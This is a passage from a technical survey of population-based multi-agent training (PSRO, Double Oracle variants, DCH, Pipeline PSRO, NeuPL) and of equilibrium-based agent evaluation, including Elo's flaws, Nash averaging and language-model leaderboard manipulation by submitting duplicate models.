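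| e | First against third | Weight on first | Weight on second | Weight on third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.417 | 0.167 | 0.417 |
| 0.49 | −0.02 | 0.497 | 0.007 | 0.497 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.51 | 0.02 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

As e rises to 1/2, the equilibrium weights move smoothly towards (1/2, 0, 1/2), and just above 1/2 they jump to (1, 0, 0). The equilibrium is unique when e is slightly below or above 1/2. At exactly 1/2, the first and third policies tie, and every mixture of the two with at least half the weight on the first is an equilibrium. The maximum-entropy rule picks (1/2, 0, 1/2) from this set.

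An estimated table can easily fall on the wrong side of such a jump. If we halve all the payoffs, which does not change the equilibrium, we can read them as win rate minus loss rate. At e = 0.49, the first policy's payoff against the third is then −0.01, which means it wins 49.5% of their games. The standard error over 400 games is 0.05, so the first policy comes out ahead in about four samples in ten, and the equilibrium computed from those samples gives it all the weight. It would take 40,000 games to put the true payoff two standard errors from zero.

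The jump affects training because an agent that trains only against the first policy never plays the third. Two runs with identical populations can therefore train their next agents against very different opponents because a close match happened to end differently. The new agents may then have different weaknesses, and the populations can diverge.

The mixture's performance against the existing population is much more stable. Suppose every cell of the estimated table is within d of its true value, and p is an equilibrium of the estimated table.

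- In the estimated table, no policy earns more than 0 against p.
- A policy's payoff against p is a weighted average of cells, so its true payoff is at most d.
- In any symmetric zero-sum table, p earns exactly 0 against itself. No policy in the population can therefore gain more than d by replacing p.

Balduzzi and colleagues prove this bound for symmetric zero-sum tables. Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues prove a bound of 2d for general games in *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2018), where the estimate of what a player already earns can also be off by d. In the example, if the solver wrongly puts all the weight on the first policy at e = 0.49, half the weight is misplaced, but the third policy gains only 0.01 on the halved scale. The bound covers only policies in the table, so it does not limit what a newly trained agent could gain.

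### Solving the meta-game while the population grows

The solvers described so far work on a fixed population and must finish before the next policy is added. Double oracle with multiplicative weights often takes thousands of steps to add a single policy. Dinh and colleagues proposed Online Double Oracle, which updates the weights and looks for new policies in the same loop. At each step, both players update the weights on the policies they have. Each player then searches the full game for the best response to the opponent's average play since the player's last restart. If the response is new, the player adds it to their population, resets all their policies to equal weights, and restarts the running average. Otherwise, the updates continue.

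With payoffs between 0 and 1 and exact best responses at every step, the players' average strategies after T steps form an equilibrium of the full game up to an error of

√(k₁ ln k₁ / 2T) + √(k₂ ln k₂ / 2T),

where k₁ and k₂ are the sizes of the two final populations. For short, the error is of order √(k ln k / T), where k is the larger of the two. The size of the full game does not appear in the formula, but in the worst case k equals it. Dinh and colleagues had no theorem to rule this out. In random games with a fixed size of equilibrium support, they found that k levelled off as the game grew.

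The restarts account for much of this error. Wang and colleagues point out that restarting with equal weights treats a new policy as if it had no history, although the algorithm chose it because it does well against the opponent's past play. Each restart also discards the information the solver had gathered about the older policies. Their method, Virtual Double Oracle, gives the new policy the weight it would have had if it had been in the population from the start.

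This takes little extra work. In multiplicative weights, only a policy's total past payoff matters. Payoffs are linear in the opponent's mixture, so a policy's total over τ steps is τ times its payoff against the opponent's average mixture over those steps. The newcomer's weight is therefore proportional to

exp(η × τ × its payoff against the opponent's average mixture).

PSRO can calculate this payoff from the results already in the new row of the payoff table, without playing more games.

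Suppose a population has two policies with weights 2 and 1, and the newcomer's past results give it a weight of 3. Virtual Double Oracle plays the older policies with probabilities 1/3 and 1/6, keeping their ratio of 2 to 1, and the newcomer with probability 1/2. Online Double Oracle would give each policy 1/3. At the learning rate of 1/11 that Wang and colleagues used in their experiments, a weight of 3 rather than 1 means the newcomer would have earned about 12 points more in total than the weaker of the older policies.

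Each addition adds a term to the regret bound equal to the logarithm of the factor by which the total weight grows. In the example, the total grows from 3 to 6, so the term is ln 2. If these terms sum to no more than a constant times k, the error is of order √(k/T), without the factor ln k. The result also requires exact payoffs and a fixed learning rate suited to k and T. Wang and colleagues did not prove that the sum stays within this limit, though their measurements suggest it does.

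Unlike the rate for Online Double Oracle, which covers every policy in the full game, the rate for Virtual Double Oracle covers only the policies already discovered. It does not include any gain available to an undiscovered policy. The saving is also modest, since √(ln k) is 2.2 for a population of 130, about the size in the experiments on Leduc poker.

Wang and colleagues compared the new weights with equal restarts, keeping the search for new policies the same. In Kuhn poker, which uses three cards, Virtual Double Oracle needed about 20 searches to build a population whose equilibrium was essentially unexploitable in the full game, while equal restarts needed about 55. Virtual Double Oracle also had lower exploitability in Leduc poker.

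These results came from exact best responses, which PSRO doesn't have. In a second set of tests, the researchers either replaced 10% of the new policy's decisions with random moves or computed its response to a sample of only ten opponents. With both kinds of error, Virtual Double Oracle did worse than equal restarts in Leduc poker and in a four-card version of Goofspiel, a bidding game. As τ grows, the exponential puts nearly all the weight on the policy with the best record, even if it earned that record against poor early responses.

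Dividing the exponent by a constant reduces this concentration. A constant of 1 gives Virtual Double Oracle, and an infinite constant gives equal restarts. With inexact responses, 50 was the best of the tested values in both games and beat equal restarts. But the researchers picked the best value for each game after seeing the results, and they have no rule for choosing it in advance.

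## Training a new agent against the equilibrium mixture

Once the meta-solver has set the weights, the oracle has to produce a policy that beats the weighted mixture of opponents.

### A hidden opponent

When the opponents are fixed, finding a best response is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. Their moves are part of the environment's randomness, so what happens next depends only on the current situation, the agent's action and chance.

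When an opponent is drawn from a meta-strategy, the learner does not know which policy it is facing. Suppose a game consists of two rounds of rock-paper-scissors, and the population has three policies, which always play rock, always paper and always scissors. With weights of 1/3 each, any first move earns 0 on average. The first round reveals the opponent's policy, so a learner that remembers that round can win the second every time, while a learner without memory still averages 0.

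To the learner, the mixture behaves like a single opponent whose moves depend on the history of the game. Let pₖ be the weight on policy k, rₖ(h) the probability that policy k would have made all the opponent's moves in the history h, and πₖ(a | h) the probability that it plays a next. After h, the opponent plays a with probability

Σₖ pₖ rₖ(h) πₖ(a | h) / Σₖ pₖ rₖ(h).

In the example, after a first move of rock, r is 1 for the policy that always plays rock and 0 for the other two, so the opponent is certain to play rock again. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that a mixture is equivalent to such a single policy if players never forget what they have seen and done. Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026) point out in *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* that the problem becomes an ordinary one again if the whole history is treated as the current situation.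 In practice, this means giving the learner a network with memory.

In *NeuPL*, Liu, Marris and colleagues (2022) observed agents learning to identify their opponents in running-with-scissors. In this game, two players walk around a grid collecting rocks, papers and scissors, seeing only a small patch in front of them, and then compare their collections by the usual rules. The first three policies each collected one kind of item. An equal mixture of these policies would be unbeatable if players had to choose blindly, but the fourth policy beat it by learning to watch its opponent before committing itself, and the fifth learned to deceive the fourth.

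### When the search falls short

A learner that has stopped improving may have found a best response, or it may be stuck on a mediocre policy that small changes do not improve. The training curve looks the same in both cases, so researchers choose a limit on training steps or a threshold for improvement by hand. Weak policies enter the population if training stops too early, and most of the computing goes into policies that are no longer improving if it stops too late.

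The loop can stall if the new policy fails to beat the current mixture. In a symmetric zero-sum game, the mixture then still ties with or beats every policy in the enlarged population, so it is still an equilibrium. Unless the solver picks a different equilibrium, the next round trains against the same opponents. Progress then depends on another training run, with different random numbers, producing a better policy.

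The same failure makes the population look stronger than it is, as in the earlier case of the missed fourth strategy. An approximate response gives only a lower bound on what an opponent could gain, as Bighashdel and colleagues note in their survey.

Later rounds are particularly prone to this because each new network normally starts with random weights. It has to relearn how to move and how to interpret what it sees while facing opponents it rarely beats. Liu and colleagues tested the effect in running-with-scissors by training new agents against equilibria over the first two, four and seven policies of a finished population. Some agents started from random weights, while others inherited an earlier network's perception and memory components. Against the equilibrium over two policies, both kinds succeeded, though agents with random weights took longer. Against those over four or seven, agents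 with random weights failed even after prolonged training, while agents that inherited enough skill still learned to win.

Such a failure can end the process too early. Liu, Marris and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Population Learning beyond Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, trained a population to play capture-the-flag in teams of two. After each round, they trained six new agents against the current mixture and recorded the best result. Agents that started from random weights found no further improvements after three rounds, while agents with inherited perception and memory kept finding them through the fifth.

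An inexact response can also help. If the population contains only rock, the exact response is to always play paper, which scissors beats every time. A learner that plays paper 80% of the time and the other two moves 10% each also beats rock, and scissors earns only 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 against it. The inexact policy therefore gives a less exploitable population after one round. Liu and colleagues suggest this explains their 2024 results in Leduc poker, where the possible gain from deviating fell faster with learned responses than with exact ones for the first 20 rounds.

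### Deep Cognitive Hierarchies

Lanctot and colleagues recognised in 2017 that relearning basic skills would make PSRO slow. They proposed Deep Cognitive Hierarchies (DCH), which trains all the rounds at the same time. The user fixes the number of levels, K, before training. Level 0 plays at random, and each player has a separate process for every higher level, so two players with ten levels need 20 processes. Each process trains one policy against a mixture of opponents from lower levels and adjusts the weights of its own mixture as results come in. It periodically saves its work to a shared disk and loads the other processes' latest versions.

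This saves waiting time, because level 7 can start learning to move while level 2 is still improving. It also removes the need for a central payoff table. With n players, that table has Kⁿ entries, whereas the storage for DCH grows as n²K². DCH's storage advantage appears only with more than two players, because with two players both grow as K² and DCH also has to store copies of whole networks.

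In exchange, DCH only approximates PSRO. Each process trains against slightly outdated opponents whose policies are still changing, so the proof for double oracle no longer applies.

### Laser tag and Leduc poker in 2017

Lanctot and colleagues used DCH to test whether training against mixtures prevents agents from depending on a particular partner. Their measure, joint-policy correlation, is the source of the laser tag losses given earlier. Every first player meets every second player from all the training runs, and the average points over 100 games go into a square table. The diagonal holds pairs that trained together, and the other cells hold pairs of strangers. If D is the average on the diagonal and O the average elsewhere, the proportional loss is

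(D − O) / D.

In laser tag, an agent sees 17 squares ahead, 10 to each side and 2 behind. It earns a point by hitting the other player twice, which sends that player to another part of the map. A game lasts 1,000 steps. The table compares ten-level DCH agents with agents that learned independently in pairs. The losses are calculated from the averages.

| Map | Training | Trained together | Strangers | Loss |
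| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | Independent | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% |
| Small | DCH | 28.20 | 26.63 | 5.6% |
| Medium | Independent | 23.06 | 9.06 | 60.7% |
| Medium | DCH | 27.00 | 23.45 | 13.1% |
| Large | Independent | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% |
| Large | DCH | 18.72 | 15.90 | 15.1% |

For the medium map, Lanctot and colleagues report losses of 62.5% and 8.2%, which do not match their averages, but the improvement is large whether one uses the reported losses or recalculates them. On the large map, DCH agents scored nearly three times as much as independent learners when playing with agents they had not trained with. Most of the benefit came from the first few levels. The loss on that map was 24.6% with three levels, 15.6% with five and about 15% with ten.

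Lanctot and colleagues also tested the highest-level policy in place of the mixture. It lost 14.7% on the small map and 27% on the medium one, and they concluded that the mixture matters during play as well as training. But on the large map, the single policy lost 11.8%, less than the mixture did.

Broader training also lowered scores where agents did not need it. In a game where both players score a point once each has reached its own destination, independent learners paired with unfamiliar partners earned 106.3 points, while DCH agents in the same situation earned 91.5.

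These experiments support training against mixtures in general more than they support using equilibrium weights. The DCH solvers gave every policy a minimum weight, including policies an equilibrium would leave out. Laser tag is also not zero-sum, since a player who is hit loses no points. The table records the points both players earn together, so a small loss does not mean an agent is hard to exploit.

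Lanctot and colleagues measured exploitability directly in Leduc poker, comparing PSRO and DCH with neural fictitious self-play, which trains a second network to imitate the average of an agent's past responses. PSRO and DCH became less exploitable faster at the start, but then levelled off, and neural fictitious self-play eventually reached lower exploitability. Lanctot and colleagues think the averaging network in neural fictitious self-play mixes actions more accurately late in a hand, while PSRO can only mix whole policies chosen before the deal.

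PSRO and DCH won more against fixed opponents, which included a random player and a near-equilibrium strategy with a NashConv of 0.064. That strategy came from 500 passes of counterfactual regret minimisation, a standard poker method that goes through the entire game tree. DCH was least exploitable when every policy received at least 40% of an equal share of the weight, but it won the most against fixed opponents when that minimum was 10%.

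### Freezing the pipeline from the bottom

In DCH, a low level can change at any time, which changes the target for every level above it. McAleer and colleagues found that this prevented convergence even in random games with exact best responses. Small random differences in the computed equilibrium led low levels to switch to another response, and the change spread to the levels above. Gradually reducing the learning rate fixed this but could make convergence slow, and the right schedule is hard to find for deep networks. DCH also fails if the user chooses too few levels to hold the policies required for the equilibrium.

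Pipeline PSRO trains policies in parallel but freezes them one at a time. The population has frozen policies at the bottom and active ones above them. Each active policy trains against the equilibrium mixture of the policies below it. When the lowest active policy stops improving, the program freezes it and starts a new one at the top.

The four-strategy game from earlier shows how this works. Suppose rock is already frozen and three policies are active:

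1. The lowest active policy trains against rock and moves towards paper.
2. As it does so, the equilibrium of rock and this policy shifts onto the latter, so the second active policy starts moving towards scissors.
3. The third trains against the equilibrium of all three below it. Once these are rock, paper and scissors, it learns the fourth strategy.
4. The program freezes paper. The second policy now trains against the equilibrium of two frozen policies, but it has already learned most of what it needs.

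The program may freeze only the lowest active policy, because it is the only one whose opponents can no longer change. That policy finishes training against the same mixture it would have faced in ordinary PSRO. With exact responses, the frozen policies are therefore the ones double oracle would add, so Pipeline PSRO converges to an equilibrium in every finite two-player zero-sum game.

The method shortens training time but doesn't reduce the total computing required. McAleer and colleagues expect the speed-up to be less than proportional to the number of processors, because the higher policies spend part of their training against opponents that later change. Liu and colleagues add that every policy still learns the basic skills from scratch, so each unit of computing produces no more learning than before. The program also has to detect when a policy has stopped improving, and it can still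 mistakenly freeze one that is only temporarily stuck.

McAleer and colleagues ran each method in Leduc poker with three parallel learners and three random seeds. Pipeline PSRO reached an exploitability of 0.4 almost twice as fast as a simpler method in which all the learners trained against the same mixture of frozen policies. Neither DCH nor rectified Nash ever reached a low exploitability.

McAleer and colleagues applied Pipeline PSRO to Barrage Stratego, in which each player has eight pieces whose identities the opponent cannot see. The game tree has about 10⁵⁰ positions. After 820,000 training games, the population won an average of 71% of its games against four existing programs, with results ranging from 65% to 81%. This made it the strongest Barrage program of 2020, although earlier programs could not beat even intermediate human players. They also reported that each new response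 gained less than the one before, which they took as a sign of falling exploitability. But gains would also shrink if the learners were increasingly failing to find weaknesses.

### One network for the whole population

Neural population learning (NeuPL), which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2022, avoids relearning by storing every policy in a single network. The network receives the current observations and a list of weights over opponent policies, and plays the response to that mixture. It plays the second policy when all the weight is on the first, and the third when the weights are the equilibrium of the first two. All policies share the parts for perception and memory, and the opponent weights enter only in the final layers, so every policy can use what another learns about moving around.

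All the policies train together, and none is frozen. Identical lists of weights produce the same policy, so the number of distinct policies grows only when the equilibrium includes the latest one. In running-with-scissors, this number levelled off at 12 even when Liu and colleagues allowed more. NeuPL also needs less simulation because a second network predicts the payoff table from the training games, about 30% of which the researchers set aside for this purpose.

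Liu and colleagues compared a NeuPL population of up to eight policies with PSRO populations of eight. They computed the value of a game in which each side chooses a mixture of policies from its own population. NeuPL won, even against PSRO runs with twice as many training steps. It also won when each PSRO policy started from the weights of the previous one, so inherited weights alone do not explain the result. The comparison covers one game, with three runs of each PSRO version, and does not measure how much a policy outside both populations could exploit either one.

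The original convergence proof assumes that every best response is exact, unique and found in finite time. The policies can then settle in order, because the first never changes, which lets the second settle, then the third, and so on. In 2024, Liu and colleagues showed that this argument can fail when policies share a network. In their counterexample, the first player announces a direction, and the second player wins by choosing a different one. If the first player always announces left, the second learns how to respond to left but gets no training for any other announcement. Its responses to other announcements can drift whenever the shared network changes, without making it a worse response to "left". Any later policy that trains against it then faces an opponent whose behaviour can keep changing.

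The argument holds if training reaches every situation with positive probability, which is probably true of running-with-scissors but not of games in general. The 2024 version removes this condition. At the start of each round, it freezes a copy of the network and trains the new policy against that copy. Meanwhile, the shared network learns to imitate the new policy and to keep playing all the old ones as the copy does. If the imitation is exact, the guarantee holds. The drawback is that the method adds policies one round at a time, as PSRO does, though new learners can still reuse the network's perception and memory. In six small games, it stored up to 64 policies per player and converged about as fast as a version with exact responses.

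### One set of games for every player

In an asymmetric game, PSRO normally trains a separate response for each player, and each training run needs its own games. Joint Experience Best Response, which Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek published in February 2026, collects one set of games in which all players follow their current meta-strategies. It then trains every player's new policy on those games. This divides the number of training games by the number of players.

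The record is limited to what the current mixtures do. In the second round of the four-strategy game, both players put all their weight on paper, so every recorded game is paper against paper. A learner limited to the record cannot discover that scissors beats paper. The method stayed close to PSRO in Kuhn poker, where ordinary play covers almost every situation, but stagnated at a higher exploitability in Leduc poker.

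Bighashdel and colleagues tried three remedies in Leduc poker:

- **Caution.** The new policy copies the old mixture wherever the record has too few examples. This did better than the basic method but still far worse than PSRO, even though the researchers chose the best threshold in each round with hindsight.
- **Exploration.** While collecting games, players depart from their mixture with probability δ at each move. Random moves helped most at δ = 0.1 and did harm above 0.4. It worked better to take the moves from the policy currently in training. With δ = 0.5, this nearly matched PSRO with half as many training games.
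- **Occasional separate training.** Adding ordinary PSRO responses every tenth round closed the remaining gap. Over 100 rounds with 10,000 games per training run, this takes 1.1 million games instead of 2 million.

They did not report how PSRO performs when each player's budget is halved, so it is unclear how much of the saving comes from sharing games and how much from PSRO's original budget being larger than it needed.

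Exploration also weakens the guarantee, because players respond to a distorted version of the mixture. Bighashdel and colleagues prove that if each response comes within ε of the best one against the distorted mixture, the final result is an approximate equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε + 2Rδ by changing strategy. Here R is the difference between the highest and lowest possible payoffs. At δ = 0.5 the bound is ε + R, which guarantees nothing because no player can gain more than R. In Leduc poker, where payoffs range from −13 to 13, the bound allows a gain of more than 5 chips even at δ = 0.1.

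The proof also treats δ as the chance that a player departs from the mixture during a game, although players can depart at every move. An opponent who makes five moves with δ = 0.1 departs at least once in up to 41% of games. For games with several moves, this larger probability should replace δ in the bound.

In three simulated environments with continuous movement, the version with δ = 0.5 again performed about as well as PSRO. No exact best response is available there, so the researchers trained three new opponents for each player, with double the usual budget, and used the strongest to estimate exploitability, which again gives only a lower bound. The method reduces only the number of games needed for training, and PSRO still has to simulate the matches that fill the payoff table.

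## Using the equilibrium to evaluate agents

The payoff table that PSRO uses to choose opponents can also be used to rank the agents in it. Researchers usually average each agent's results or fit Elo ratings. Both methods give every opponent in the table equal weight, so the ranking depends on which agents the table includes.

### What averages and Elo get wrong

Elo gives each agent i a rating rᵢ and predicts that i beats j with probability

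1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400)).

After each game, Elo changes a player's rating by 16 or 32 times the difference between the result (1 or 0) and the predicted win probability. Balduzzi and colleagues show that the ratings settle when each agent's predicted win rates, summed over all opponents, equal its actual ones. Every prediction can still be wrong when these totals match. In rock-paper-scissors, all three moves win equally often, so they get the same rating, and Elo predicts an even match between paper and rock, though paper always wins.

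Real cycles cause the same problem. For the three Go programs in the first section, Elo predicted that the value-network version would beat the policy-network version in 41% of games and Zen in 58%. It actually won 70% and 40%. Balduzzi and colleagues reduced these errors by giving each agent two more numbers, c and d, and adding cᵢdⱼ − cⱼdᵢ to the difference between the ratings of agents i and j. This term changes sign when the players swap places, so it can represent a cycle. The two predictions became 72% and 46%, so both favored the program that won more games.

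The second problem, that adding copies of an agent changes the other agents' ratings, remains even with better predictions. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 90% of games, so all three have equal Elo ratings. Adding a copy of C raises B's rating relative to A's, because B usually beats both copies and A usually loses to them. The gap between A and B grows to more than 120 points, and Elo now predicts that B wins about two thirds of its games against A, although A still wins 90% of them.

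Copies of an agent also distort ratings when there is no cycle. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three agents, where A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. With one of each, the best-fitting Elo ratings give A a 78% chance of beating C. With ten copies of B, that chance drops to about 63%.

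Leaderboards for language models share this weakness. On sites such as Arena (formerly LMArena), users enter a prompt and vote for one of two answers from anonymous models. The site then fits a Bradley–Terry model, which uses Elo's formula but counts old and new votes equally. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) used about 100,000 of these votes on 55 models. For each model, the researchers added up to ten copies of whichever other model helped it most, giving each copy the same results as the original. One model rose from 19th place to 4th, though most gained between one and seven places.

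Fleisig and colleagues trace this to the Borda count, an election rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks below it. Suppose one voter prefers A to B and another prefers B to A, so the two candidates tie. A third candidate, C, then enters, and both voters rank it just below A, making their orders A, C, B and B, A, C. A now has 3 points and B has 2, although neither voter has changed their mind about A and B. To reduce this effect, Fleisig and colleagues gave less weight to wins by models near the bottom of the table. This cut the largest possible gain from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81.

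Companies can also gain by submitting copies of their own models. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, prove that this is possible even if all voters have the same tastes and the Bradley–Terry model is correct. Each copy receives its own random sample of votes, and the company only needs the luckier copy to come first. They propose asking each company to rank its own models. If the votes contradict that ranking, all the models involved receive the lowest of their scores, so a lucky copy cannot finish above an unlucky one. With s votes per pair, a company can then gain at most order 1/√s by deviating from submitting each model once.

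### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed a more general answer to copies in 2018. Nash averaging scores agents against the equilibrium mixture instead of against everyone equally. It has three steps:

1. Turn each win probability pᵢⱼ into log-odds, Aᵢⱼ = ln(pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)).
2. Find the maximum-entropy equilibrium p* of the table A.
3. Give agent i the score Aᵢ₁p*₁ + … + Aᵢₙp*ₙ.

Using log-odds as the payoff makes the method comparable with Elo, because if Elo's predictions are exactly right, the log-odds of winning a match equal the difference between the two players' ratings, up to a constant factor. The log-odds are infinite when one side wins every game, as the policy-network version did against Zen, so those results need to be adjusted. Win rate minus loss rate also works as a payoff.

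For example, the same cycle could have two copies of C and win rates of 99%, which correspond to log-odds of 4.6.

| | A | B | C₁ | C₂ | Uniform average | Equilibrium weight | Nash average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **A** | 0 | 4.6 | −4.6 | −4.6 | −1.15 | 1/3 | 0 |
| **B** | −4.6 | 0 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 1.15 | 1/3 | 0 |
| **C₁** | 4.6 | −4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |
| **C₂** | 4.6 | −4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |

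The uniform average ranks B first and A last. The equilibrium gives C and its copy a total weight of 1/3, the same as C had without the copy. A's score is therefore 4.6/3 − 4.6/6 − 4.6/6 = 0, and the other scores are also 0, so all the agents tie, as in the original cycle.

This works because only the total weight on the two copies affects any agent's score. Adding copies doesn't change a Nash average if the original table has only one equilibrium, but it can if there are several. Balduzzi and colleagues' conclusion that copies never change a Nash average is therefore too broad.

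The earlier policies X and Y always draw with each other and get probability 1/2 each under the maximum-entropy rule. A third policy, Z, which loses to X by 1 and to Y by 2, scores −1.5. If a second copy of Y is added, the rule gives 1/3 to X and 1/3 to each copy of Y, and Z's score falls to −5/3. The leaders, X and Y, still score 0. Exact ties like this are rare in measured results, but the example shows that the maximum-entropy rule does not guarantee that scores stay the same when a policy is copied. This sensitivity to copies becomes a serious problem in games that are not zero-sum.

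### Agents against tasks

Researchers often compare agents by their scores on a set of tasks instead of having them play each other. Balduzzi and colleagues turn this comparison into a zero-sum game as well. One player chooses a mixture of agents to maximize the expected score, and the other chooses a mixture of tasks to minimize it. An agent's Nash average is its expected score on the equilibrium mixture of tasks.

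They illustrate the problem of duplicate tasks with three agents and three tasks, plus a close variant of the third task. The last column of the table below gives the Nash averages.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Variant of task 3 | Average of first three | Average of all four | Nash average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **A** | 89 | 93 | 76 | 77 | 86 | 83.75 | 85.06 |
| **B** | 85 | 85 | 85 | 84 | 85 | 84.75 | 85 |
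| **C** | 79 | 74 | 99 | 98 | 84 | 87.5 | 85.06 |

The variant reverses the ranking by average score. At equilibrium, task 1 has a weight of 23/33, task 3 has 10/33, and task 2, on which A does best, has zero. These weights are the same with or without the variant, so the Nash averages don't change. A and C tie for first because each is strong where the other is weak.

In 2018 Balduzzi and colleagues applied the method to Atari video games, then the standard test for reinforcement learning. Their table listed the scores of 20 players, including a human and a program that moved at random, on 54 games, with the scores in each game scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Five players tied for first, including the human, and the method gave weight to only five games. Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that programs had not yet surpassed people, and that programs looked better under uniform averages because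 the set contained too many games that suited them.

That conclusion is out of date. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 scored above the human benchmark in all 57 games of the standard set, so no weighting of the games can produce a tie between it and the human.

### What the scores leave out

The five-way tie arose because every agent in the support must do equally well against the equilibrium. Otherwise, the player would move weight from the worse agents to the better ones. Nash averaging therefore cannot separate the leading agents unless one of them takes all the weight. Ranking the tied agents by weight would not help, because an agent's weight falls when someone enters a copy of it.

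The result also depends on which agents are included. Lanctot and colleagues applied Nash averaging to eight Atari programs and found a four-way tie for first, with all the weight on the games Assault, Boxing, Breakout and Venture. When they added the human and random players, the human joined the tie and one of the original four programs dropped out. The weight moved to Montezuma's Revenge, Breakout, Gopher and Asterix, so Breakout was the only game that had weight both times. Adding players could affect the scores by changing the equilibrium and by changing the lowest and highest scores used for scaling.

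Without scaling, a single task with unusual scores can determine the whole evaluation. In Skiing, every program scores below −10,000, so the task player puts all its weight on Skiing and the other 53 games have no effect on the result.

Scaling does not remove the adversarial viewpoint. In AgentBench, a 2023 test of language models on eight tasks, GPT-4 came first on every task except online shopping. Nash averaging gave shopping a weight of 0.865, and GPT-4 tied with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. This assessment is reasonable if an opponent will choose the tasks, but most users of language models choose their own. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that their method takes control of the weights away from users, who may have good reasons to prefer different ones.

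Measurement errors can also affect the scores, because the jump in the equilibrium weights described earlier carries over to them. As e passes 1/2 in that example, the second policy's Nash average drops from 0 to −1.5. The method also doesn't remove the luck that Hays and colleagues describe, since noise can give the luckier of two copies all their shared weight, as with the two copies of scissors earlier.

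### Comparing two populations

In PSRO the aim is a strong population, and its members may be weak on their own. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues therefore proposed relative population performance in their 2019 paper. It compares populations P and Q by the value of a game in which each side picks a mixture from its own population:

v(P, Q) = max over p of (min over q of pᵀA_PQ q),

where A_PQ contains the payoffs of the policies in P against those in Q. This is also how the researchers behind NeuPL compared it with PSRO. Copies make no difference to the value, and adding a policy to P can never lower it, because P's player can ignore the addition. There is also no need to select an equilibrium, since they all give the same value.

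If P is rock and paper, and Q is paper and scissors, the payoffs to P are:

| | Paper | Scissors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Rock** | −1 | 1 |
| **Paper** | 0 | −1 |

A population of rock and paper does best against a population of paper and scissors by playing rock a third of the time, which earns −1/3 on average against either reply. The second population therefore wins by 1/3. By the same calculation, scissors and rock beat paper and scissors, and rock and paper beat scissors and rock. Populations can therefore form cycles, as single policies can, and a new population that beats the previous one may still lose to an older one.

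This problem would disappear if Q contained every policy in the full game, but nobody can build such a Q for a large game. In a symmetric zero-sum game, −v(P, Q) would then equal the population exploitability of P, which is the lowest exploitability that any mixture of P's members can reach.

### Unbeaten within the pool

A top score only shows that an agent, or a mixture of agents, is competitive with the other entries. In the four-strategy game from earlier, rock, paper and scissors each have a Nash average of 0 when the pool contains only those three, although the missing fourth strategy beats each of them.

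The direct way to test a finished agent is to train an attacker against it, as Timbers and colleagues do. A successful attack proves that the agent has a weakness. Like PSRO's learned responses, though, an attacker gives only a lower bound on exploitability, because a stronger one may exist. An agent that withstands the attack may therefore still have weaknesses.

Lower bounds are also hard to compare. If attackers earn 0.1 against one agent and 0.3 against another, the first agent may still be more exploitable, because its weakness may be harder to find. Giving the attackers the same training budget makes the comparison fairer but does not rule this out.

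The bound is estimated from a limited number of games. If researchers train several attackers and report the highest result, some of that result will be luck, so the estimate can exceed the true exploitability. They can avoid this bias by choosing the best attacker, then measuring it in new games.

### A game of prompts and models

Language models could be scored as agents, with prompts as the tasks. But the task player would put its weight on the hardest prompts. A prompt that every model fails would take all the weight and leave the models tied.

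*Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes a game with three players. One chooses a prompt, and the other two, the "king" and the "rebel", each choose a model to answer it.

- The king earns between −1 and 1, depending on how strongly a judge prefers the king's answer to the rebel's.
- The rebel earns the opposite, except that choosing the same model as the king always earns −1.
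- The prompt player earns the absolute value of the king's payoff, so it looks for prompts that separate the two models.

A model's rating is how much the king would gain by switching from the equilibrium strategy to that model. No player can gain by switching away from an exact equilibrium, so the highest possible rating is 0. Prompts are rated the same way.

This game is not zero-sum, because the prompt player gains whenever either model wins clearly. It can have many equilibria, with different payoffs and ratings. Liu and colleagues use the game of Chicken to show why choosing the equilibrium with maximum entropy fails. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. The first number in each cell is the row driver's payoff.

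| | Swerve | Straight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Swerve** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Straight** | 1, −1 | −12, −12 |

There are three equilibria. In two of them, one driver swerves and the other goes straight. In the third, each driver swerves with probability 11/12, and both moves have an expected payoff of −1/12. The drivers' entropies add up to 0.574 in the third equilibrium and 0 in the other two, so the rule selects the third.

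If both drivers get a second, identical way of going straight, the driver who goes straight in a one-sided equilibrium can split the probability evenly between the copies, which gives an entropy of ln 2 = 0.693. Splitting raises the third equilibrium's total entropy to only 0.689, so the rule no longer selects it. The rule also cannot choose between the other two, because they have equal entropy. The ratings change even though the drivers have no new options. In either one-sided equilibrium, the driver who swerves would earn −12 by going straight and −1 by swerving, whereas the two moves used to earn the same.

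### Entropy that ignores copies

Liu and colleagues replace ordinary entropy with affinity entropy, which takes into account how similar the moves are. With the setting they used, it is

H(x) = 1 − Σᵢ (Σⱼ Uᵢⱼ xⱼ)².

Here x lists the probabilities of the moves. U starts as a table of similarities between moves, with 1 for two moves that always have the same payoff and values near 0 for very different ones. Each column is then divided by a constant so that the squares of its entries add up to 1.

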